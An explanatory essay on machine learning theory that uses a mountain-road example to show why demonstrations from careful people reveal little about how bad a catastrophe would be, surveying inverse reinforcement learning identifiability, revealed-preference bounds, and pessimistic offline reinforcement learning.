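# The unknown value of catastrophic states that demonstrators never visit

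## Why careful behavior says little about disasters

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from records of people or other machines doing it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The approach also lets a robot learn without experimenting around people. But competent people avoid disasters, so the records contain few or none, and a machine that learns from those records gets very little information about how bad a disaster would be.

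### States, rewards and demonstrations

In this field, a state is a situation, such as a car's position, speed and distance from the edge of the road. An action is something the car can do in that state. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good or bad it is, and a cost is a negative reward.

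Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The learner usually gathers its data by trial and error. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline version, in which the learner has only a fixed dataset, often the log of an earlier policy, and can make no new trials.

Learning from demonstrations usually starts from the behavior of a demonstrator, the person or policy to copy (many papers write "expert"), without a ready-made reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the two main approaches. Behavior cloning trains a model, such as a neural network, to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, and uses no reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the demonstrator's behavior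 the best choice, then trains a policy to collect that reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the difference as one between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way.

The textbook's example is a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection and can fail at one the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning could learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies on streets missing from the demonstrations. This method is therefore the natural candidate for recovering people's judgement about disasters.

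The support of a policy is the set of states and actions it reaches with nonzero probability. Coverage is how much of what a learner may need to know lies inside the support of its data. Chen and colleagues point out that full coverage is often unrealistic, because the learner did not choose how the data were collected. It may also be unnecessary if the aim is only to find one good policy. But some coverage is essential. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the data leave out what the target policy would visit, no method can reliably improve on the behavior that produced the data without further assumptions.

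### The mountain road

Two roads lead from a village to a town. The mountain road saves 10 units of time, but each trip on it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of going over the edge. The long road is safe. The village drivers know the odds and always take the long road. A machine receives the complete log of their trips, which contains no falls and no driving on the mountain road.

The support of this log includes the junction, the long road and the town, but not the mountain road or the ravine below it. A longer log would not help, because the additional trips would also take the long road. In *Offline Inverse RL*, a mathematical study of inverse reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) make the general point that steps outside the support never appear in the data, even with infinitely many samples.

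Behavior cloning does well here, at least at first, because the cloned policy takes the long road every time, as the drivers do. *Physical AI* warns, however, that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the machine meets. If a detour puts the car on the mountain road, the clone has not been trained to drive there.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a different problem, in that too many explanations fit. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed behavior would have been the best available. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives several reasons why this set is large, often infinite. A reward function that gives every state and action the same number makes all behavior equally good, so it fits any log. Multiplying a reward function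 by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is best. The demonstrator's behavior may also be the best available under two quite different reward functions. Lazzati and colleagues mention an especially simple reward function that gives 0 to whatever the demonstrator does and −1 to everything else. It fits the village drivers perfectly, but it penalizes driving into the ravine no more than any other departure from what they did.

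Suppose the learner somehow establishes that the drivers avoid the mountain road because of the ravine. Their choice then gives a lower bound on the loss from a fall, but no upper bound. The drivers would take the long road, and the log would be the same, whether a fall was twice as bad as that bound or a thousand times as bad.

In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) encountered this problem in a small simulation. The simulated world is a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side and a goal at the cliff's far end. Entering a cliff square ends the run with a very large negative reward. As a baseline, they gave an existing inverse reinforcement learning method 10,000 runs of a simulated expert. The method correctly identified the cliff and the goal but massively underestimated the penalty for falling. Hanslope and Aitchison suspect that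 it needed far more runs.

The baseline infers the size of a loss by assuming that the expert slips now and then, and less often when the consequences are worse. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after that action and β sets how strongly the expert favors higher-scoring actions. With β at 1, an action that scores 20 points below the alternative occurs about once in 500 million choices, and one that scores 30 points below it about once in 10 trillion. Ten thousand runs would almost certainly contain neither, so they could not separate the bad action from the much worse one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same kind of slightly random expert and shows that no number of demonstrations reveals a change in the reward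 at a state that no policy can reach. The ravine is a milder case, because an expert of this kind would eventually reach it, though far too rarely for anyone to learn from it. The village drivers never reach it, because they never take the mountain road.

### Dynamics, recovery and value

The drivers' log lacks three different things, and it matters which of them a remedy supplies.

Data from drivers who avoid the mountain road doesn't show the dynamics of a fall: how the gravel gives way, how far the car drops, and what state the car and driver are in afterwards. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if a learner has only the demonstrator's data, and so doesn't know where other actions lead, it can be sure only of reward functions that give the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as every other action in the same state. The true reward function isn't one of these, because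 the mountain road saves time and so has the higher immediate reward. The drivers reject it only for what may follow. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that once the learner knows where the rejected action leads, and that this differs from where the chosen one leads, it can be sure of some reward functions that give the rejected action more immediate reward. A learner that knows the dynamics can therefore attribute the drivers' avoidance to the ravine rather than to the road itself, but it still can't tell how bad the ravine is.

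The log also has few examples of recovery, because careful drivers seldom let a wheel stray onto the shoulder and so seldom have to steer back. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains why cloned policies suffer from this. Small prediction errors add up, and the machine drifts into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it performs worse and drifts further. One standard remedy is DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the action she would have taken there, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. This repairs the driving but doesn't reveal how bad a fall would be, because the expert would label a car with one wheel on the shoulder "steer left" whether the fall meant a loss of 20,000 units or 20 million.

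The remaining unknown is the value that the reward function should assign to the fall. Of the gaps that careful behavior leaves, this is the hardest to close, and neither of the remedies above closes it. Even a perfect simulation of the fall would end with a wreck at the bottom of the ravine, and somebody would still have to decide how bad that wreck is compared with 10 units of time.

The three are easy to confuse because they all come from the same empty region of the data, so any new data from that region seems to resolve them all. Simulated crashes, for instance, give a driving system examples that logs of ordinary driving lack, and the system may then avoid crashes better even though no one has determined how bad a crash is. The theory of offline learning can add to the confusion. Chen and colleagues treat limited coverage as a basic difficulty of the field, but for simplicity they assume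 that the learner already has the exact reward function, and they remark that unknown rewards add only moderate technical difficulty. That is reasonable when each recorded step includes its reward, but demonstrations usually include no rewards, so better coverage of the dynamics can leave the value of unvisited states as uncertain as before.

On a usual trip this matters little, because the machine can take the long road. But when snow closes the long road, the machine has to choose between the mountain road and canceling the trip. A good choice then depends on how bad a fall is, and the drivers' log does not contain that information.

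### Why the learner cannot simply find out

A catastrophic state is one whose loss is very large and which nobody can undo. A wrong turn isn't catastrophic, because the driver can make up the lost time, and neither is a broken cup, because the loss is small. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for errors that can't be repaired, such as a self-driving car's crash, which the car cannot make up for by driving superbly afterwards.

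In most of reinforcement learning, a learner estimates an unknown reward by trying the action, observing the reward and correcting its estimate. On the mountain road, this means driving until the car falls. A learner that took the road 1,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one fall, and after falling, the car could no longer use what it had learned. Steier makes a similar point about medicine, where a clinical trial cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while the algorithm converges.

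Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory relies on assumptions that avoid this problem. Some work lets the learner return to the start at regular intervals, and some assumes that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach compares the learner only with the best it could still do from the state it has reached, so the mistakes that brought it there don't count against it. By that measure, a learner that has wrecked its car at the bottom of a ravine counts as successful, because it can do nothing better from there.

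Without such assumptions, the difficulty is logical, and better algorithms do not remove it. Plaut and colleagues illustrate it with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. If it avoids an action, it may miss the high reward, and if it tries one, it may be stuck with the low reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result unless the agent gets information from outside its own experience.

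Demonstrations are one such outside source, and they work well for choosing a road, since the drivers' log is enough to keep a machine off the mountain. But they don't show how large the loss from a fall would be. Practice in a simulator, where falls do no harm, doesn't show this either, because the programmer chooses the penalty for a simulated fall. Plaut and colleagues add that sufficiently general systems will meet situations that no controlled training setting contained.

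Researchers have proposed five ways to handle the missing value. Some would limit the machine to what people have demonstrated. Others would have it assume the worst about whatever its data do not cover and defer to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose the action for it. Plaut and colleagues' agent, for example, asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. A third group would get the missing judgement directly from people. Hanslope and Aitchison would instead infer it from carefulness, the extra effort, time or money that people spend to make a bad outcome less likely. A fifth approach is to create the examples that the records lack. These approaches differ on whether a machine has to know the size of the loss at all, and on whether it can infer caution from what people do or has to assume it from the start.

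## What avoiding a state reveals about its value

The village drivers give up 10 units of time to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into the ravine. Let p be the chance of a fall, and let L be how much worse a fall is than a safe arrival by the mountain road. Compared with the long road, the mountain road gains 10 units and loses p × L on average. If the drivers care about the average outcome, their refusal to take it means that p × L is at least 10. Since p is 1 in 1,000, L is at least 10,000.

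Now suppose the village widens the mountain road. The chance of a fall drops to 1 in 100,000, the road still saves 10 units, and the drivers start to use it. The trip is worth taking only if L/100,000 is no more than 10, so L is at most 1,000,000. A learner can infer this upper bound from the drivers' willingness to take the risk, without seeing a fall. In 1,000 trips, there is only about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one.

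Suppose also that the town lies at the foot of the cliff, so that driving off the edge would get the car there 10 units sooner. No driver does this. But because the fall is certain (p = 1), the refusal shows only that L is more than 10, which might also be true of the loss from a dented door.

A person who turns down a gain g because of a risk p reveals a loss of at least g/p, and a person who accepts reveals a loss of at most g/p. The avoidance an observer can be surest of, such as never driving off a cliff on purpose, is the least informative, because dividing by a large p gives a small lower bound. The most informative refusals are of tiny risks for large gains. If a demonstrator refuses every risk she is offered, however small, her choices keep raising the lower bound but never set an upper one, so they are also consistent with an infinite loss.

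The two bounds in the example differ by a factor of 100, and more choices would narrow the gap. A road with a 1 in 10,000 risk would split the range at 100,000, and three choices placed this well would bring the upper bound within a factor of two of the lower bound. But villagers can only choose among existing roads, which weren't designed to help a learner.

### The set of rewards that fit

The general version of this argument goes back to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, who described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, restates their result for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

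(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a holds the probabilities for taking action a in every state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. So the inequality means that, in every state, the policy's action leads to next states at least as valuable on average as those from any other action.

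Each inequality is linear in the rewards, so it rules out all reward functions on one side of a flat boundary. The feasible reward set contains the reward functions that satisfy every inequality. One such inequality is that L is at least 10,000, but refusals alone never give an upper bound on L.

Algorithms that must return a single reward function therefore have to get the missing number from somewhere other than the demonstrations. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, minus a penalty λ on the size of the rewards. On the mountain road, if the learner already knows what time is worth, the margin is L/1,000 − 10 and the penalty is λL. For the same driver behavior, the method returns the largest loss the programmer allows when λ is below 0.001, because the total rises with L, and the floor of 10,000 when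 λ is above 0.001, because the total falls with L.

Another common method matches feature counts, which measure how often the demonstrator encounters each feature of the world. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that matching these counts is enough to imitate a policy but does not determine the reward weights. The drivers' log contains no falls, and a policy with no falls matches that count whatever weight the reward gives a fall.

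So far the learner has known the demonstrator's whole policy and all the dynamics. A fixed log supplies neither outside its support. Not knowing the rest of the policy does little harm. Lazzati and colleagues drop the older requirement that the demonstrator's behavior be optimal in every state, including states she never enters, and require only that no other policy would earn more from the starting point. They show that what she would do outside the support then has no bearing on which rewards fit. For a reward to fit, the rejected action must be no better than the chosen one, whatever she might do after taking it. This can raise the lower bound on L. Suppose a driver could take the mountain road slowly, saving only 4 units but cutting the risk to 1 in 10,000. A driver who avoids the road also rejects that option, so L must be at least 40,000.

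Missing data about the dynamics is a much more serious problem. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the data leave part of the dynamics uncovered, a learner cannot recover the true feasible set, however much data it has. It can only bound that set between a smaller one, containing the reward functions that fit under every version of the dynamics consistent with the data, and a larger one, containing those that fit under at least one version.

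If the learner does not know p, the mountain road might mean a certain fall, so the larger set includes every loss of 10 or more. The road might also be perfectly safe, in which case no loss explains the drivers' choice, so the learner cannot be sure of the true reward function. Without p, the lower bound on the loss drops from 10,000 to 10, the same bound that follows from the drivers' refusal to drive off the cliff.

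Data from less careful drivers would help. If they made 3,000 trips on the mountain road without a fall, the learner could be about 95 percent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, and the lower bound of 10,000 would hold again. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO uses a second dataset in this way. It sorts candidate reward functions into those that almost certainly fit, those that almost certainly don't, and those that can't be classified from the data.

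### A demonstrator who sometimes slips

The inequalities assume a demonstrator who never errs. Much recent theory instead uses the slightly random demonstrator from Hanslope and Aitchison's baseline, who chooses by the exponential rule with parameter β. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive this rule from an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varied behavior. Economists derive the same rule in dynamic discrete choice models, where a person's reward from each option includes a random shock that the person feels and the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both models give the same choice probabilities when the bonus and the shocks have matching scales, so no record of behavior could distinguish them.

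In principle, randomness removes the floor-and-ceiling problem. Because every available action has some chance of occurring, the ratio of two actions' frequencies gives the exact difference between their values. If a driver takes the mountain road on 1 percent of trips and β is 1, she values the long road about 4.6 units more, so L is about 14,600.

Even unlimited data doesn't fully determine the reward function. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) established exactly how much remains undetermined in the economists' models, and Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the machine learning version. The reward is determined only up to potential shaping. If you give each state any number Φ(s), add Φ(s) to the reward for acting in that state, and subtract the discounted average of Φ over the states that may follow, every choice stays the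 same, because the amount subtracted before reaching a state cancels, on average, the amount added there. With n states, n such numbers can be chosen freely.

Because of this freedom, reward functions that disagree about a disaster can produce the same driving. Ignoring discounting, one reward function might assign a loss of 20,000 to the bottom of the ravine, while another makes the ravine harmless and gives a penalty of 20 for setting out on the mountain road. Drivers on this road behave identically under both. If the village builds a guardrail that prevents all falls, however, a machine with the first reward function starts using the road and a machine with the second still avoids it. If the road instead crumbles until the chance of a fall is 1 in 10, the expected loss under the first function rises from 20 to 2,000, but the penalty under the second stays at 20. A machine with the second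 function would then make the trip for 100 units, and a machine with the first would refuse.

Economists usually address this problem by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. Kang gives the example of a well-known model of bus maintenance, in which the reference action is to replace the engine and the analyst supplies its cost. The data then determine the other rewards. But the analyst must also fix a reward for the wreck at the bottom of the ravine. If the analyst sets it to zero by convention, the method returns the reward function with the toll. To set it to the true loss, the analyst would have to know that loss already.

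*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that potential shaping isn't the only remaining freedom in a reward function, which can also change arbitrarily on events that the demonstrator's policy never produces. The random demonstrator does fall occasionally, but so rarely that in practice the loss is almost as hard to determine. On the mountain road, the long road's advantage is L/1,000 − 10 units, so a loss of 30,000 makes it 20 units and a loss of 40,000 makes it 30. The 10,000 simulated runs could not separate these two gaps. With β at 1, a village that makes 1,000 trips a day would wait more than 1,300 years for someone to choose the short road even at the smaller gap, so no real dataset would be large enough to distinguish the two losses.

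A log with no slips still raises the lower bound on L, but slowly. After a million trips without a slip, a learner can be about 95 percent confident that L is above 22,700. After a billion, the bound is only 29,600. Each thousandfold increase in trips adds about 6,900, because the frequency of slips falls exponentially as the loss grows. The calculation assumes β is known. A learner that had to estimate β would need to see the same drivers make other choices to tell a careful driver with a moderate loss from a sloppy one with a large loss.

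### Other reasons for staying away

All of these bounds use the true odds of a fall, but drivers act on the odds they believe, so their choices constrain only the product of the loss L and the believed chance of suffering it. If they think the mountain road kills one driver in ten, their refusal shows that L is at least 100, but a learner that uses the true odds of 1 in 1,000 infers a minimum of 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The error is more dangerous when drivers underestimate the risk. If they believe it is 1 in a million and take the road, they reveal only that L is at most 10 million. A learner using the true odds concludes that L is at most 10,000, and it will accept risks for them that they would refuse.

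Magnac and Thesmar assume that people know the true probabilities of what follows each action, and call this quite a strong assumption. They note that when people always choose the best option, nobody observes what would follow from the other options, so beliefs about those have to be right for some other reason. In their model, people can learn the odds from others, because random tastes sometimes lead someone else to take the option. Learning the odds of a rare disaster this way requires many other people, some of whom have to suffer it.

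A demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about how bad a danger would be for her if she is unaware of it. If a driver has never heard of the ravine, she assigns zero probability to falling into it, so taking the mountain road is consistent with any loss from a fall. If she takes the long road, she has some other reason. Similarly, a family that burns charcoal indoors without knowing about carbon monoxide doesn't reveal how much they would want to avoid being poisoned.

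Drivers may also keep to the long road because a parent told them to, or because they always have. A log can't rule this out. Magnac and Thesmar note that one can't determine how much people discount the future from data on their choices, because for any model of a forward-looking person, some model of a person who doesn't look ahead fits the data equally well. Drivers who dread the ravine can therefore leave the same logs as drivers who merely dislike the mountain road and never think about where it might lead. A machine that copies the drivers' habit will be safe as long as the habit suits the roads.

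The inference also assumes that the drivers could have taken the mountain road. If snow closed it during the months that the log covers, they never refused it, but a learner that lists it among their options will still derive a floor of 10,000. If the drivers especially dislike gambles, they will refuse some that are worth taking on average, and the floor will be too high.

### Whether more demonstrators or more roads would help

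Observing more drivers who face the same choice and refuse the mountain road does not raise the floor, but observing drivers with different stakes can move both bounds. A courier who would gain 50 units from the road and still refuses it raises the floor to 50,000. A doctor who takes the road to reach a dying patient, with 5,000 units at stake, sets a ceiling of 5,000,000. Combining these bounds works only if the courier and the doctor would lose the same amount in a fall and judge the odds alike.

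Imperfect drivers can also provide an upper bound on L, the loss from a fall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who fall short of the best policy by no more than a declared amount. It intersects the reward sets that each demonstrator allows and proves that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the intersection. The intersection strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator visits states and actions that nobody had visited and her declared shortfall is small enough. Suppose a visitor takes the mountain road every day, and the learner is told that this leaves her at most 5 units worse off per trip. Then L/1,000 − 10 is at most 5, so L is at most 15,000, which is close to the lower bound. But somebody has to declare the 5 units, and it is hard to see how anyone could without already knowing how bad a fall is.

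The stronger results use several environments, which share the same states and actions but have different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that observing random demonstrators who share one reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, determines the reward function up to an added constant. A second environment helps because, for example, a toll on the mountain road and a loss in the ravine predict the same behavior before the village builds the guardrail but different behavior afterwards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for "sufficiently different". The data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the two environments' transition matrices has rank 2n − 1, where n is the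 number of states. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environments to observe, which gives reward functions that transfer better than those learned from random environments.

However, Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. This matters less for the ravine than it may seem, because what remains unknown is an amount added equally to every outcome in the same weather. That amount doesn't change how much worse it is to fall in the snow than to arrive safely in the snow.

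A more serious limit is that a learner gains no information about a state from additional environments if the state is out of reach in all of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves the related result that how far an environment narrows down the reward depends on how much the available paths differ in their features. From a second village with no cliff, a learner would learn a good deal about the value of time but nothing about falling.

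Estimating the value of a catastrophic state requires an environment that offers a small, known chance of reaching it in exchange for a known gain that is close to the expected loss. On a mountain road with a 1 in 3,500 risk of a fall, the random drivers would take the road on about 81 percent of trips if the loss from a fall were 30,000 and on about 19 percent if it were 40,000. A few dozen trips would be enough to distinguish these two losses, which more than a thousand years of trips on the original road could not do. The chance that any of those few dozen trips ended in the ravine would be less than 1 percent.

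Amin and Singh designed a procedure of this kind for an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will. It first has the demonstrator choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The demonstrator can't leave either state after the gamble. The experimenter moves α up or down after each answer to approach the point of indifference. In the village, the worst state is the ravine and the best is an early arrival. A driver who is indifferent between arriving 10 units late and a gamble with α at 1 in 50,000 reveals a loss of 500,000 for the ravine. About 20 halvings bring α down to one in a million, and Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the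 precision required.

However, α must be known very precisely. An error of 0.01 would be tolerable when comparing ordinary rewards, but here it can leave the learner knowing only that L is at least 1,000. The driver must also believe the stated odds and face a real ravine. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic for a learner to have this much control over the world, and they also study one that can only choose among the available environments. They tested that version on 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only move the walls. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for some state's reward, on a scale that ran to 10. The mazes contained one large reward, five small ones and no penalties, so the tests did not include a catastrophic state.

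## Staying inside the demonstrated data

A machine that copies the village drivers takes the long road whether the penalty for a fall is 10,001 units or 10 billion. More generally, a machine that never goes where careful people never went doesn't need to know how bad those places are. Copying is the simplest way to handle the missing value. It is also hard to improve on when the machine does the same job on the same roads, because the drivers have already weighed the danger and the machine copies their decision.

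Behavior cloning is a crude way to stay inside the demonstrated data. It copies the demonstrators' mistakes and doesn't predict whether a familiar action will lead to an unfamiliar state. Offline reinforcement learning plans ahead and can improve on the behavior in its data. It stays among the recorded states through pessimism, which means valuing whatever the data don't cover at or near the worst that remains possible.

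### Why a learner overrates what it has rarely tried

Without pessimism, a learner tends to prefer the actions it knows least about. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains why with a one-step problem. Suppose ten roads are equally good, and trip results on each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains 100 trips on each of nine roads and one trip on the tenth. The recorded average for each of the nine will typically be off by about 0.1, and the tenth road's by about 1. A learner that picks the highest average will choose the tenth road about 44 percent of the time, and when it does, it will overrate that road by about 0.9 on average. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one is often high by luck, and luck has the largest effect on the roads with the fewest trips.

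When disasters are rare, a learner with little data will usually overrate a risky choice. If one village driver had taken the mountain road once, the log would show an arrival 10 units early in 999 cases out of 1,000. The learner would then rate the mountain road 10 units above the long road. If a fall loses 30,000 units, the mountain road is actually about 20 units worse on average.

The remedy in Jin and colleagues' paper, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of the task. For each state and action, the algorithm averages the recorded rewards plus the values it has already given to the states that followed, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In each state it picks the action with the highest remaining value and passes that value back to the step before. When there are few enough states to count visits, the penalty can be b/√n, where n is the number of times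 the action appears in the data for that state and b sets the degree of pessimism. The penalty uses a square root because the error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 examples of an action, the penalty is a tenth of what it is with one, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth. An action with no data has no average, so the algorithm gives it the lowest value the problem allows.

Learners that can experiment often use the same term with the opposite sign, as a bonus that draws them toward whatever they have seldom tried. An offline learner cannot experiment, so it uses the term as a penalty. Passing values back from later states to earlier ones matters as much as the penalty itself, because an action with plenty of data should still get a low value if it leads to a state where the data run out.

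Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's own path, so poor data about other roads does not affect the bound. They also show that, when rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, no method could do better with the same data, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with a compact form of the coverage requirement, which is that the ratio of how often the best policy visits each state and action to how often they appear in the data must be finite. The village log easily meets this requirement if the long road is the best choice, but if the mountain road is best, the ratio is infinite, and the machine may lose 10 units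 on every trip without ever learning that it does.

The first drawback of this approach is that a machine trained on the log will keep driving the long way round even if the village builds a guardrail after the log ends. Jin and colleagues' lower bound means that this is not a flaw in the algorithm, because a learner with this log cannot know that the road has become safe.

The second difficulty is that once the log contains a few trips on the mountain road, choosing the penalty requires knowing the size of the loss. Suppose b = 10, which looks reasonable if the recorded trips differ by about 10 units. After 100 trips without a fall, which has a 90 percent chance of happening, the penalty is 1 and the mountain road looks 9 units better than the long road. With b = 30,000, the penalty stays above 10 until the log has 9 million trips, which would include about 9,000 falls. The guarantees cover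 this case only if b reflects the full range of possible outcomes. Jin and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. To fit the village's rewards into that range, someone would have to divide them by the largest possible loss, which requires knowing that loss.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a later method that rates each policy by a lower bound over all the value functions consistent with the data, instead of penalizing each state and action separately. This needs weaker assumptions, but the problem of range remains, because the lowest value consistent with the data depends on which value functions the designer allowed at the start.

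The claim that the machine needn't know the loss is strongest for actions with no data. For those actions, the designer needs only a low enough value, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on plainly wrong rewards. One task used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward quickly and staying upright. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues kept the recorded movements but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained an offline algorithm called ATAC on each version.

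In the scores below, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The first column names the kind of policy that produced the data. "Medium-replay" data come from many different policies.

| Hopper data | Score of the data | Behavior cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, random reward | ATAC, negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
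| Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

On the medium data, the policies trained on wrong rewards scored higher than the one trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for more than 997 of the 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 for the policy trained on the true reward and 457 for the policies that generated the data. The negated reward favors falling early and moving backwards, but the hopper trained on it stayed up and hopped forward.

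In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent on a five-by-five grid has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for every other move. The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route that runs into the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until time runs out. Behavior cloning copies the more common route and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets the highest possible score, 0.92, whether it is trained with the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

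The lava episodes stop early, so the data contain nothing after that point. The algorithm assigns the lowest value, called the floor, to the point where the data run out and passes it back along the route to the lava. Only the route to the key has data for all 20 steps, so the algorithm chooses it whatever the recorded rewards are. The floor only has to be low enough to outweigh any wrong reward for touching lava, such as the 1 unit given by the negated reward. A floor of −100 would therefore produce the same route as a floor of −1,000,000.

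Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove a general version of it. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint into it. The problem is to find the policy with the highest reward among those with zero cost, where the cost is 1 for every state and action outside the support of the data. The proof covers all the reward functions that match the recorded one inside the data and differ from it outside. A pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every one of them, including one that gives a large penalty for leaving the data, so its policy can leave only rarely.

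The proof also gives the size of the penalty. If a policy could gain at most K by straying slightly outside the data, and people will tolerate a chance δ that it strays, the penalty must be about K/δ, which has the same form as the bound g/p that a driver reveals by refusing a risk. With 10 units to gain and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is about 10,000 units. The true loss does not appear in the formula, but it should affect the choice of δ. A 1 in 1,000 chance of straying may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a scratched door but is far too high when it is a death.

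### When staying inside the data is enough

A policy that stays inside the data can be no better than the behavior the data permit. Li and colleagues say that data have a positive bias if every policy that stays inside them and scores nearly as high as possible under the wrong reward also scores nearly as high as possible under the true one. Data from an optimal policy have this bias because the only way to stay inside them is to behave optimally, which is why the scores in the expert row are all close together. Data also have this bias when longer episodes are better, as with the hopper, whose falls end episodes early. Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias.

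The village log is of the first kind, and so are many records of careful people. But the condition fails easily. It failed on the medium-replay data in the table, where ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and 48.1 with the negated one. These data come from varied policies, so they include many ways to stay upright, only some of which are good. Episodes of another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, never end early, so their length gives no information about their quality. On the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, ATAC scored 47.4 with the true reward and 33.7 with the zero reward, slightly below the 35.9 of plain behavior cloning.

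Varied data can make offline learning less safe when the reward is wrong or missing, because it widens the boundary that kept the learner safe. Engineers usually want as much variety as possible because it helps a learner that has the right reward. If a reckless driver joins the village and makes 500 trips on the mountain road, there is a 61 percent chance that she never falls. The mountain road is then inside the support of the data, and a learner whose reward doesn't account for the ravine has a reason to take it. Li and colleagues warn that data can even be biased against what the user wants, in which case offline learning may go wrong with the right reward too.

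The bias also depends on how people treat the end of a recording, so they must still specify which endings are disasters, even though they don't have to specify how bad a fall is. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the hopper fell. Otherwise the algorithm could have treated a fallen hopper as one that stays safely inside the data forever. In a set of robot-arm tasks, they instead marked the moment of success as a state that lasts forever, because successful and failed attempts would otherwise have had the same length. If the village log had stopped at each arrival without such a mark, a pessimistic learner might have treated reaching the town as the point where the data run out, and circled the village instead.

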